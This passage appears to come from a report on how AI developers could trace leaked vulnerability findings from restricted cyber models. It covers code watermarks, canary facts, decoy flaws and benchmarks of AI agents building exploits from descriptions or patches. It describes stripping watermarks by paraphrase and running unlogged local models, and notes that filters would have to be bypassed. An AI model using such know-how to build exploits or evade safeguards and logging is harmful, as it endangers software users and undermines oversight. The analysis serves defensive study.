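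Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, examined where such classifiers go wrong, using 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers. Pieces shorter than 200 tokens contained too little evidence of style, and programmers tended to write alike when a problem had few good solutions. On a set of programming puzzles, the classifier identified 94% of authors in C# but only 64% in C++. Dipongkor and colleagues attributed the gap to greater similarity among the C++ solutions. The number of authors probably contributed too, since the set had 142 for C++ and only four for C#. Code altered to disguise its author fooled an older neural classifier 42% of the time, but most of the newer models they tested were harder to fool.

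An exploit may be short and constrained by the flaw it uses, so it resembles the hard cases more than the contest programs. The developer in the fictional file-sharing case would also need code samples from up to 1,250 people. This type of classifier must pick someone from the group, so it would pick an innocent person if a stranger had written the exploit, either after a phone call from a vetted user or after finding the flaw alone.

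### Recognising a model

A developer can generate as many samples of its own model's code as it likes. Bisztray and colleagues used 32,000 C programs from eight models to build a classifier that identifies which model wrote each one. The classifier was right 97.6% of the time when choosing between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and 95.4% of the time when choosing among five models from different companies.

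In a follow-up on JavaScript, *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs from 20 models. The accuracy of BERT, a standard classifier, fell as the number of candidate models grew, from 97.9% with five models from different families to 89.6% with ten and 82.0% with twenty. When all five candidates were GPT models, accuracy was 90.2%, and most errors were between closely related models. This suggests that a restricted model's code may be harder to distinguish from code by its developer's public models than from code by unrelated models.

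The team also altered the programs with standard software tools. One tool replaced descriptive names with short ones. In another version, a tool scrambled the whole program and a second tool partly restored it. Their own classifier, CodeT5-JSA, lost only a few percentage points:

| Candidate models | Original code | Shortened names | Scrambled, then partly restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all GPT models | 95.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
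| 10 | 93.6% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| 20 | 86.0% | 83.6% | 79.9% |

Some of the trace is therefore in the structure of the code, including how data moves from one step to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the data routes of two programs by the same model had an average similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.19 for programs by different models. But the paper reports separate training times for each version of the code, which suggests that the classifier was trained on altered programs. The alterations were also mechanical. Tihanyi and colleagues leave harsher rewriting and code from models that aren't on the classifier's list to future work.

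When a second model rewrites the code, the rewrite may show the second model's habits. Bisztray and colleagues describe an earlier classifier, LPcodedec, that could often tell which of several models had paraphrased a human's program. Reports differ on how much paraphrasing hurts the simpler task of telling AI code from human code. Bisztray and colleagues report that F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.65 on the CodeMirage benchmark. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best detectors on the same benchmark stayed above 0.80 on paraphrased code. The two figures may refer to different detectors.

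Performance drops further under realistic conditions. Orel and colleagues collected two million programs written by people and 77 models, and tested detectors on unfamiliar programming languages, mixed human and AI code, and code made to look human. They judged the results far below what practical use requires. For a 2026 competition, Chauhan and Nur trained a classifier to label code as human or as the work of one of ten model families (*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). It was right 88.4% of the time, but 88.4% of the code was human. Its macro F1, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.086, almost exactly the score for answering "human" every time. Retraining with more weight on the rare categories raised the macro F1 to 0.345.

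Even a perfect result would not identify the leaker. All 50 organisations in the fictional case use the same restricted model, so its code has the same style whichever organisation received it.

### Comparing a suspect program with the original

A developer that still has the original in its logs can compare it directly with the suspect program. Fedorov, Monden and colleagues tested this on 352 Java files in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026). They told three language models to rewrite each file, changing its syntax, layout and structure but keeping its function. The team then converted the originals and rewrites into the low-level instructions that a computer runs, which removes layout and comments, and measured how many short sequences of instructions the versions shared.

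This worked much better than looking for a planted mark. The score averages the share of rewrites the method matched to their originals and the share of unrelated files it correctly left unmatched. It was 0.93 for rewrites by Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 0.86 for those by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. These scores are somewhat inflated because Fedorov and colleagues chose the match cut-off that gave the best score on the same files.

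The similarity survives because a rewrite has to do the same job, which determines many of the instructions. For the same reason, the similarity is weak evidence of a leak. The unrelated files came from other projects and did other jobs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can tell a rewrite from an independent solution to the same problem. To use a match as evidence of copying, an investigator would need to know how closely independently written exploits for the same flaw resemble each other.

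### Marks that pass into another model

A watermark can carry over from a text to a model trained on it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, trained models on watermarked text and then looked for traces of the watermark in the models. With access to a model's parameters, they could detect this training with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

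A language model learns by adjusting its parameters to predict the next token. Text marked with the green-list scheme has unusually many green tokens, so training on it makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens itself. The model keeps this preference when it writes new sentences. In the notation of the previous section, training lets the secret key K influence new text Y through the marked text X, by a path that bypasses the meaning M.

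Even if the preference is weak, an investigator can collect enough of the model's text to detect it. If 51% of the tokens were green where chance predicts 50%, the test would reach its threshold of 4 after about 40,000 tokens. A single 200-token exploit with the same share would score about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance.

This could help a developer that suspects a customer of distillation, or training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. It would identify the customer responsible only if each customer's answers carried a different mark. The trace can also be removed. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a student model could learn from a marked teacher without keeping a detectable mark.

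An engineer who reads a vulnerability report remembers that the server omits a check and why this matters, but has no reason to remember that the report used "omits" after one word and "skips" after another. When engineers explain the flaw to someone else, they use their own words, which have no connection with the key. Someone who had memorized the report could still pass on the mark by repeating the text.

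## Planted facts and decoy flaws

People who retell a vulnerability report keep its facts, so a developer could try to mark each vetted user's report with a unique false detail. Publishers of maps and directories have long planted false entries to catch copiers. The method is harder to use with software flaws because recipients can test the report.

### Strings and facts

A canary string is a meaningless run of characters, such as a random code in a comment at the top of an exploit script. If the same string appears elsewhere, someone almost certainly copied the file. Code that leaked from Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing programme in 2012 contained this sort of marker string. But if someone learns the technique from the script and writes a new one, the new script won't contain the string, because the string isn't part of the technique.

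A canary fact is a false statement given to one recipient, such as a claim that the file-sharing server stores old passwords in a folder that does not exist. It can survive a paraphrase, a translation or a telephone call if the leaker believes it and thinks it worth mentioning. In the notation used earlier for rewriting, a canary fact is part of the meaning M, while a canary string is only in the output X.

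*ContextLeak* (2025), a method for testing whether language models reveal private examples from their prompts, uses both types. One of its canaries is a random string, and another is a false statement, such as "the sun rises in the west." An obvious falsehood works for testing a model, but a human leaker would notice it and leave it out, so a canary fact meant for people must also be believable.

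### Four listings in a Kansas telephone directory

The best-known legal case involving canary facts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had put fictitious listings in its directory to detect copying. Feist wanted to publish a larger directory covering the areas of 11 telephone companies. Ten licensed their listings but Rural refused, so Feist used Rural's without permission.

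Feist's staff checked the data in 4,935 of Rural's listings and typically added a street address. Even so, 1,309 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones. Those four survived the check, though Rural may have planted others that Feist's staff caught.

The fictitious listings were good evidence of copying, but Feist argued that copyright did not cover what it had taken. Two lower courts sided with Rural, but the Supreme Court ruled for Feist. Copyright protects only what is original to an author, meaning the author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Rural had discovered rather than created its subscribers' names, towns and telephone numbers, and listing them alphabetically was not creative. The Court also rejected the theory that copyright rewards the labour of collecting facts.

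A software flaw is also a fact that someone discovers, so by the same reasoning, US copyright law probably would not stop a vetted user from describing a flaw in new words, even if a canary proved where the description came from. The developer would have to rely on the terms the user had accepted, and Anthropic's terms now allow a good deal of sharing.

### Invented facts in language models

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a way for owners of text to find out whether someone had trained a model on it. They invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dessert of pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents about it. After training another model on data that included these documents, they compared how well it predicted the planted facts with how well it predicted 1,000 variants,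 such as a Heritage Pie from France. They counted a z-score of −1.7 or lower as evidence that the model had learned the planted version.

In small models trained from scratch, the evidence was significant at every document length only when the team planted at least 256 documents, which was still less than 0.1% of the training text. The team then took a larger model that had finished its main training and trained it further on text that included 1,000 planted documents. The z-score was −5.4, and −4.6 after further training on trivia questions. When the team asked this model about the pie, it gave the planted answers 76.5% of the time, so an investigator could run the test on a commercial model without seeing its internal probabilities.

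Cui and colleagues also varied the wording of the planted documents, from exact repeats to paraphrases to articles in different styles. More variety weakened the mark, but the differences shrank as the number of documents grew. A model can therefore learn a fact from many wordings, but these results don't show what happens when a thief rewrites the documents before using them.

Kwok, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelRAG*, tested rewriting on databases that AI systems consult before answering a question. They added 50 entries about things that do not exist, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, and then asked the system about each one. The table gives the number of planted facts that appeared in its answers:

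| Database | Original text | After paraphrase | After translation into Chinese and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (NFCorpus) | 47 of 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Financial (FiQA) | 49 of 50 | 47 | 45 |
| General (MS-MARCO) | 39 of 50 | 26 | 28 |
| General (HotpotQA) | 46 of 50 | 35 | 33 |

Systems without the planted entries gave a matching answer at most 1% of the time, so even 26 matches are very strong evidence that a system had access to them. Watermarks in word choice did much worse. On the medical database, paraphrasing reduced the z-score of one such watermark, WARD, from 3.40 to −0.44.

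Marks used to detect distillation have the same weakness. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) note in *Asking Back* that paraphrasing a model's answers before training another model on them can remove existing marks. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instead planted an arbitrary association between two items in a model's written reasoning. Models trained on that reasoning picked up the association, and the test for it raised almost no false alarms.

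Kwok and colleagues suggest that a database owner could also trace individual users by giving each one a different set of planted facts from a larger pool. In their experiments the pool held 500 facts. If each of 50 users received a random 50 of them, about five users would have any given fact, so an investigator would need two or more facts to identify one user with any confidence.

Someone who leaks a single finding is unlikely to leak a planted one, known as a canary. Kwok and colleagues calculate that if a thief takes 5% of a database with 50 planted entries, the owner will detect the theft only about 11% of the time. They also tested databases in which one entry in 1,000 was false. A vetted user who leaked one random finding from such a database would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a canary. To trace leaks this small, a developer would have to put a canary in nearly every report.

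Checking facts against outside sources can also expose planted ones. Kwok and colleagues told an AI agent to ignore anything in the database that it could not confirm by searching the web. Between 0 and 15 of the 50 planted facts survived, depending on the database, but the agent also refused to answer 42–72% of ordinary questions. Many true facts in a private database appear nowhere else, so the agent could not tell them from the false ones. Decoy software flaws lack this protection, because anyone with a copy of the program can test a reported flaw directly.

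### Decoy flaws

A decoy flaw is a nonexistent or harmless flaw that the developer reports to only one user. Suppose the developer tells one of the 50 organisations that the file-sharing server mishandles a rare type of request, when the server handles it correctly. If attackers later send such requests to servers around the world, they probably got the idea from the report given to that organisation.

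*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) applies similar reasoning to decoy services, which are fake machines with deliberate weaknesses. The defender assumes that any visitor who exploits the weakness is malicious. The defender runs the decoy and can see everything that happens on it, whereas attempts on a decoy flaw would mostly happen on other people's servers. The developer would learn of them only if the servers' owners kept records and shared them. An attempt would not prove malice either, since a maintainer who received the report legitimately would send the same request to test it.

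Testing is also the main reason a false report may never leave the organisation. The user's staff will normally try to reproduce a flaw before acting on it, and a criminal buyer has good reason to do the same before paying, so a report that fails the test is useless to both.

In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 300 runs in which an AI agent searched open-source programs for flaws. Checking a suspected flaw took about 11 times as long as coming up with it, and the agent gave up on 63% of the checks it began. So a decoy flaw could go unrefuted for a while, but a leaker would still have no working exploit to offer.

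### Harmless bugs that pass a test

A decoy would be more convincing if the program really crashed. Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018) showed in *Chaff Bugs* that this is feasible. To waste attackers' time, they added thousands of bugs to three real programs: the web server nginx, a tool that identifies file types and a library for compressed audio. Some bugs let an attacker overwrite a variable that the program never uses. Others let the attacker overwrite sensitive data, but only with values that at worst crash the program.

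The altered programs still handled ordinary inputs correctly. An automatic tool for checking whether crashes are dangerous rated all 2,864 of the added bugs it examined as exploitable or probably exploitable.

A developer could adapt the idea for tracing with the vendor's help. The vendor would add 50 harmless bugs to the file-sharing server, and the developer would tell each organisation about a different one. Every copy of the server would contain all 50 bugs, so only the reports would differ. Each report would pass a simple test, because the server would crash as described.

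But once a bug is in the server, outsiders can find it too. Hu and colleagues ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks, on each program for 24 hours. The fuzzer found 55 of 864 added bugs in nginx, 350 of 1,000 in the file tool and 315 of 1,000 in the audio library. Today's AI models would probably find more. Nobody could find an invented flaw independently, and a decoy that passes a test loses much of that advantage.

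Hu and colleagues also note that their bugs had recognisable features that could help an attacker pick them out. They say the method suits only programs where a crash caused by one user does not interrupt service for others. They ruled out open-source software, partly because later changes to the code could make a harmless bug exploitable. This excludes the open-source projects where Anthropic reports flaws.

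RedHerring, the system that Zhang and colleagues built after studying the 300 runs, does work in open-source code. It adds dangerous-looking code that no input can reach. In one version, the defender multiplies two secret primes to get a number N and publishes N with a second number, A. The program reaches this code only if the input's square leaves the remainder A when divided by N. The defender chooses A so that no such input exists, and can prove this quickly using the primes. If the primes are large enough, proving it without them would take impractically long.

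Agents running on five models found 38.7–60.4% fewer real flaws when each program contained five RedHerring decoys. One agent correctly suspected a decoy and still submitted five failed attempts to trigger it. RedHerring wasted attackers' effort, but it would be less useful for tracing leaks because everyone who downloads the program gets the same decoys and can notice them without a tip. A recipient who was told about a decoy could also never produce a working proof of concept for it.

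### The cost to honest users

Defenders who search the same code would waste effort too. The agents in the RedHerring tests spent 30.6–51.5% of their generated text on decoys, and a defender's agent cannot avoid this unless the code's owner reveals which parts are fake. Suspecting decoys can also hinder the search when there are none. When Zhang and colleagues warned an agent that a program might contain decoys, it found fewer real flaws in programs without them. They ran this test with only one model, but a human team that knew its reports might be false could well become more hesitant too.

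A false report could also waste the time of maintainers, regulators and other companies' security teams, since vetted users may now share findings with them.

A real planted flaw would pass every test. It would also expose everyone who runs the server to attack, and the developer would learn who had leaked it only after attackers tried to use it. No tracing benefit seems likely to justify that risk.

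A less drastic option is to add a false detail to a true report. The developer could describe a real flaw in the server and give each organisation a different date for the update that introduced it. Testing the exploit would not reveal that the date was wrong. But a leaker has little reason to mention the date, and it would not appear in the attackers' code. Leakers are more likely to pass on a detail that matters, such as which versions are vulnerable. If that detail were false, a defender might leave a vulnerable version running.

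No clear public evidence shows whether any AI developer plants false findings to trace vetted users. A developer that did so would have good reason to keep it quiet.

### Different true findings for different users

A developer can avoid planting false findings if its users hold different sets of true ones. Suppose attackers use three unpatched flaws, one each in a file-sharing server, a hospital booking system and a program that controls lifts. Several vetted users may have known about each flaw, but if only one knew about all three, the combination would point to that user. Because every finding is real, each would pass a test, and no defender would waste time on a fake.

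Users who examine different software naturally learn of different flaws, so the developer need not withhold any flaws to create these differences, and its usage logs may record them. The evidence is stronger when another user is less likely to know the same combination of flaws.

The method works poorly for popular software. Many vetted users run the same operating systems, browsers and servers, and have good reason to search those first. If 30 of the 50 organisations scan the same three popular programs and the model reports the same flaws to all of them, a leak of all those flaws only narrows the suspects from 50 to 30. Leaks of more flaws from those programs would not help if all 30 organisations had them too.

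In practice, the organisations' findings would probably differ somewhat. In the 300 runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, the agent suspected an average of 32 flaws per run and began checking only 24, so two searches of the same program could easily confirm different flaws. Longer searches would tend to remove these differences. Sharing would too, because once one organisation warns the others about a flaw, they all know about it and it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

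A combination also requires at least two leaked findings. The attackers in the file-sharing case used only one flaw, so an investigator using this method could at most identify the organisations that had that finding.

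## Experiments on rebuilding an exploit from a description

A vetted user who passes on one true finding in new words leaves no watermark or canary to detect. The harm depends on what the recipient can do with the finding. Attackers have to find a flaw, trigger it and then exploit it, and the finding lets them skip the first step. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well AI agents (language models that can run programs and use other tools) carry out the other two steps.

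### From a description to a trigger

Most of these experiments use flaws from the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number and a short description. In 2024 Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent the descriptions of 15 of these flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%), according to *FORGE* (2026), a later paper on the same task. Without the descriptions it exploited one (7%). The 15 flaws were probably easier than most. *FORGE* also cites a test on 40 critical flaws in web applications, where the best success rate was 13%.

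Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, used a much larger sample. In their system, some agents gather information and rebuild the vulnerable program, while others write an exploit and a test to check it. The system reproduced 428 of 841 recent flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In an earlier project that the paper cites, security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours each.

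However, besides the description, the agents had the program's source code and, where these were public, the patch and an existing proof of concept. Someone who hears about a flaw during an embargo usually has neither the patch nor a proof of concept.

*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to that person's. Its system, Cve2PoC, starts from a written description and the program's code. It plans an attack and writes a proof of concept, and if that fails, it either corrects the code or changes the plan. It succeeded on 82.9% of 387 flaws in npm packages, which are ready-made JavaScript components, and on 54.3% of 230 flaws in software written in Go, JavaScript and Python. The agent may still have had extra help, because its checks can include comparing the program with a repaired version.

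Newer models do well at this step whether or not their developers restrict them. In CyberGym, a test with 1,507 old flaws, a model must crash a program from a description of the flaw. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders. These small gaps suggest that a recipient would lose little by using an ordinary model such as GPT-5.5, provided it did not refuse the request. But the gaps may understate the difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the best models are already close to the test's maximum score.

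### How much detail a recipient needs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, designed a test with six levels of information. At the lowest level, a model gets only the description. At the highest, it also gets official database entries, security advisories and related material from the code-sharing site GitHub. The team had 17 models draft exploits, and another language model graded the drafts on eight criteria. The grades measure how sound a draft looks, which is weaker evidence that it works than running it would be.

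Chen and colleagues also trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on past exploits. The quality of its drafts rose by more than 42.5%, and once the team filtered out its weaker answers, it rivalled some commercial models. A recipient could run a model of that size on a home computer, and no developer would have a log of its use.

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 20 agents try to reproduce three web flaws, then tested the best three agents on 80 flaws. The agents did reasonably well on flaws in a single library but consistently failed on services that need several components running together. Their performance fell by more than a third when they had incomplete information about how to log in. Someone describing a flaw in conversation could easily leave out that sort of detail.

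Those agents were from 2025, but setting up the target was still a serious obstacle in September 2026. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents had to obtain the software built into a device, get it running on an ordinary computer and trigger a known flaw in it. They succeeded in only 8 of 150 pairings of a flaw with a model. Setup is easier for a criminal who can buy the device. It is also easier when the program can be installed from an ordinary download, as the fictional file-sharing server probably could be.

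### From a trigger to a working exploit

Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could go further and build a working exploit. It used 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the core of Linux, and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each agent had the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but no patch. To succeed, the agent had to use that flaw to read a secret it could not otherwise reach.

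With two hours for each flaw, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. The best of the other five models managed 54. Many of the flaws cannot lead to a full exploit. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can, which would mean Mythos Preview exploited 25–29% of those.

Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. When they repeated the successful attacks with the defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 and 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 still worked.

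In November, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, reported results for newer models. Their agents had no source code and no description, only compiled programs, the form in which companies deliver most commercial software. For each of 100 flaws, an agent could compare the vulnerable program with the patched one:

| Model | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited | Average cost per flaw | Average time |
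|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

The team then repeated 50 of the tasks with a written description added. GPT-5.6 triggered 43 flaws, down from 45, and exploited 10, down from 12. Kimi K3 triggered 35, up from 32, and produced its first exploit. Differences of two or three flaws could easily be due to chance.

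Descriptions may be more useful than these results indicate, because the agents in both runs already had the patched program, which showed them roughly where to look. On 20 tasks, having the patched program raised GPT-5.6's trigger rate from 55% to 90% and its exploit rate from 10% to 25%. A description leaked before the patch exists might help in much the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

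A patch shows where a flaw is without explaining it, and for the strongest models this can sometimes be enough to build an exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a report from Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for Firefox. It built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight more, at about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model, built two for Firefox and none for Windows.

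Weaker models can fail to build an exploit even when they know the flaw well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

The restricted models' lead in exploitation has been large but short-lived. In May, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models the description and patch for each of 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine, with the engine's normal defences on. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing through 18 of them. Of eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did so, and only for one flaw. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on the same benchmark and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

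Because some of the old flaws may have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on it, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The lower scores on recent flaws are probably a better guide to what an attacker could do with a newly leaked one.

OpenAI obtained these results with its production safeguards off. The version of Astra released publicly in September refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal safeguards on, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent took any action, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. An outsider with a leaked insight would therefore have to get past such filters or use a model without them. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that a less capable model could often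 trigger the flaw but would rarely produce an exploit.

### AISLE's tests of small models

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort tested whether finding a software flaw requires such a powerful model. Fort founded AISLE, a start-up whose AI system finds and patches these flaws.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight small or cheap models on one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives an attacker complete control of a machine. Fort gave them the function that contains the flaw, with some background on what it does, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw in a single reply. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only one of the eight worked out the full chain of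 reasoning behind it.

Choosing the function in advance made the models' task much easier, since a real search starts with all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. None of the models built a working exploit. They suggested ways to attack the flaw, some of them plausible, but nobody ran them.

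Chase Brower, a reader, pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the function. Fort then ran the models on both versions. They caught the real flaw every time, but did worse on the repaired version. Of the six models that examined it three times, only one correctly called it safe in all three runs, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. If a model reports a flaw in both versions, a searcher can't use its answers to tell which one is vulnerable.

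These objections weaken the case that small models can match Mythos at discovery. They matter less for a leak, because someone who has been told which function is flawed starts from the same place as Fort's models. They also know the flaw is real, so a model's false alarms about repaired code do little harm.

AISLE then searched without the hint. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model examine every file separately and then review its own findings. Fort first gave it the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Across six models, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18.

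The scanner then went through all 35,000 files with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and yielded hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, about 26 years old, that might have security consequences. All of AISLE's model use for the project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

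A cheap model can find real bugs in a large program, but someone must still separate them from false alarms. A successful test on one file does not show that the scanner would have ranked the famous flaw among the 30 or 40 that received a closer look. A tip that names the file spares the recipient this sorting, and that may be worth more than the money saved on model fees.

AISLE benefits commercially if customers believe that the surrounding system matters more than the model, because its product can use models from different companies. Anthropic, which sells access to Mythos, has the opposite interest. Fort published the models' answers and the scanner's code, so others can check the claims.

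Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and agreed with part of Fort's argument. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a group of tests that mostly measure exploitation. The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at this and Anthropic's partners had suddenly started spending much more on the search. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, reports that by November agents at every level of access had found and confirmed real flaws without human help.

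### When the artifact can stay behind

For a simple flaw, the location and type may be all a recipient needs. Suppose a vetted user tells a friend which function in the file-sharing server omits a check. If the flaw resembles those in the npm test, an agent has a good chance of producing a proof of concept from that description, perhaps for a few dollars, even though the restricted model's report and code never leave the organisation. Microsoft now sends some members of its vulnerability-sharing programme written descriptions instead of code, but this gives little protection for flaws like these.

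An exploit is harder to build from a description when the flaw is in a well-defended browser or operating system. Knowing where the flaw is leaves most of the work undone, and in May almost no public model could finish that work. A buyer would pay far more for a working exploit than for a description, so the leaker has a reason to send the code itself. Any watermark or canary in that code may help an investigator trace the leak, unless the buyer has another model rewrite the code first. As models outside the restricted programmes improve, fewer flaws will be hard enough to exploit that leakers have a reason to send code.

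A triggering input falls between the two, because it is an artifact but can be very short. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one that was five lines long, and with the defences off, the model developed it into a full exploit. Five lines have almost no room for a watermark, and a leaker could read them over the phone.

The speed of an attack is weaker evidence of what leaked than it used to be. Turning a patch into an exploit once took experts days or weeks, so an attack the day after a leak would have suggested that someone had passed on finished code. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in less than an hour. The six weeks in the fictional case would be more than enough time to build an exploit from a description.

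The attackers may not use the flaw they heard about. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview obtained the secret 226 times, but 69 of those attacks used a different flaw from the one it had been given. The same was true of 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successful attacks. Often the agent had noticed a more useful weakness in nearby code while studying the original. If a recipient's agent did the same with the file-sharing server, the developer could search its usage logs for the flaw used in the attack and find that none of the 50 organisations had received it.

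## Three suspected leaks from Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing programme

Since 2008 Microsoft has used the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give outside security companies details of flaws in its products before it releases the patches. MAPP is the closest long-running precedent for giving vetted defenders dangerous findings. Microsoft investigated suspected leaks from the program in 2012, 2021 and 2025. Microsoft publicly named a leaker only in 2012, when someone had published code that still contained parts of the original.

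### Who receives what, and when

Before MAPP, makers of antivirus software and similar products had to take Microsoft's patches apart to learn what to block, just as attackers do to find flaws to exploit. MAPP gives the defenders a head start. iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code* lists what partners received in 2012: a full explanation of the flaw, the steps that trigger it, ways to detect an attack and a proof-of-concept file. Microsoft now promises partners technical details and only occasional proof-of-concept tools.

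Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month. Under the current rules from Microsoft, a partner's tier determines how early it hears about them:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies that must by law or policy report flaws to others |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Other new partners |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share data on attacks |
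| Validate | Not published | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

All partners sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not make or sell tools for attacking networks, and they must build their own protections from what Microsoft sends. Thirty days after each release, they report which flaws their products now protect against. They must also tell Microsoft about any duty to report flaws to a third party, such as a government. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that do not meet these requirements.

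The notice periods were different at the time of the suspected leaks. In 2025 MAPP had around 100 partners, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Most got 24 hours' notice, and a smaller group could get up to two weeks. Microsoft publishes a list of partners, but outsiders have had trouble learning which are in the top tiers. Security Conversations' *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (2021) criticised this secrecy.

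Leaks are harder to trace from MAPP than from a restricted model whose users choose what to scan. Microsoft tells dozens of companies about the same flaws, so showing that one company was told about a particular flaw hardly narrows the search.

### 2012: a packet and a label

In May 2011 the researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, the part of Windows that lets someone operate one computer from another. An attack using the flaw could have spread from machine to machine by itself. Auriemma reported it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which pays researchers for flaws and passes them to the developers of the affected software. ZDI passed this one to Microsoft on 24 August 2011 (Zero Day Initiative, 2012).

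Microsoft released the patch on Tuesday 13 March 2012. By that Thursday, the company knew a proof of concept was public. The code could crash a computer but not take it over.

Auriemma recognised the packet, the block of data that the program sent to the target to trigger the flaw. In an interview on Vulners, he called it unique because he had modified it by hand. Someone working independently would have had little reason to make the same changes, so the match was strong evidence of copying. It did not show who had leaked the packet, because Auriemma, ZDI and Microsoft had all had copies.

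Two more traces pointed to Microsoft. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure* quotes Auriemma as saying that the program was compiled in November 2011, about three months after ZDI's handover, and contained the text "MSRC11678". MSRC is the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws, and the digits look like one of its case numbers. The text was probably an ordinary testing label that nobody had removed. Auriemma inferred that Microsoft had built the program around the packet.

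This made it unlikely that the leak came from Auriemma's original submission, which predated Microsoft's version. But that did not entirely clear ZDI, which was also a MAPP partner and so could have received Microsoft's version too, according to bit-tech's *Leak outs Microsoft RDP vulnerability exploit*. ZDI said it was completely confident that it had not leaked anything.

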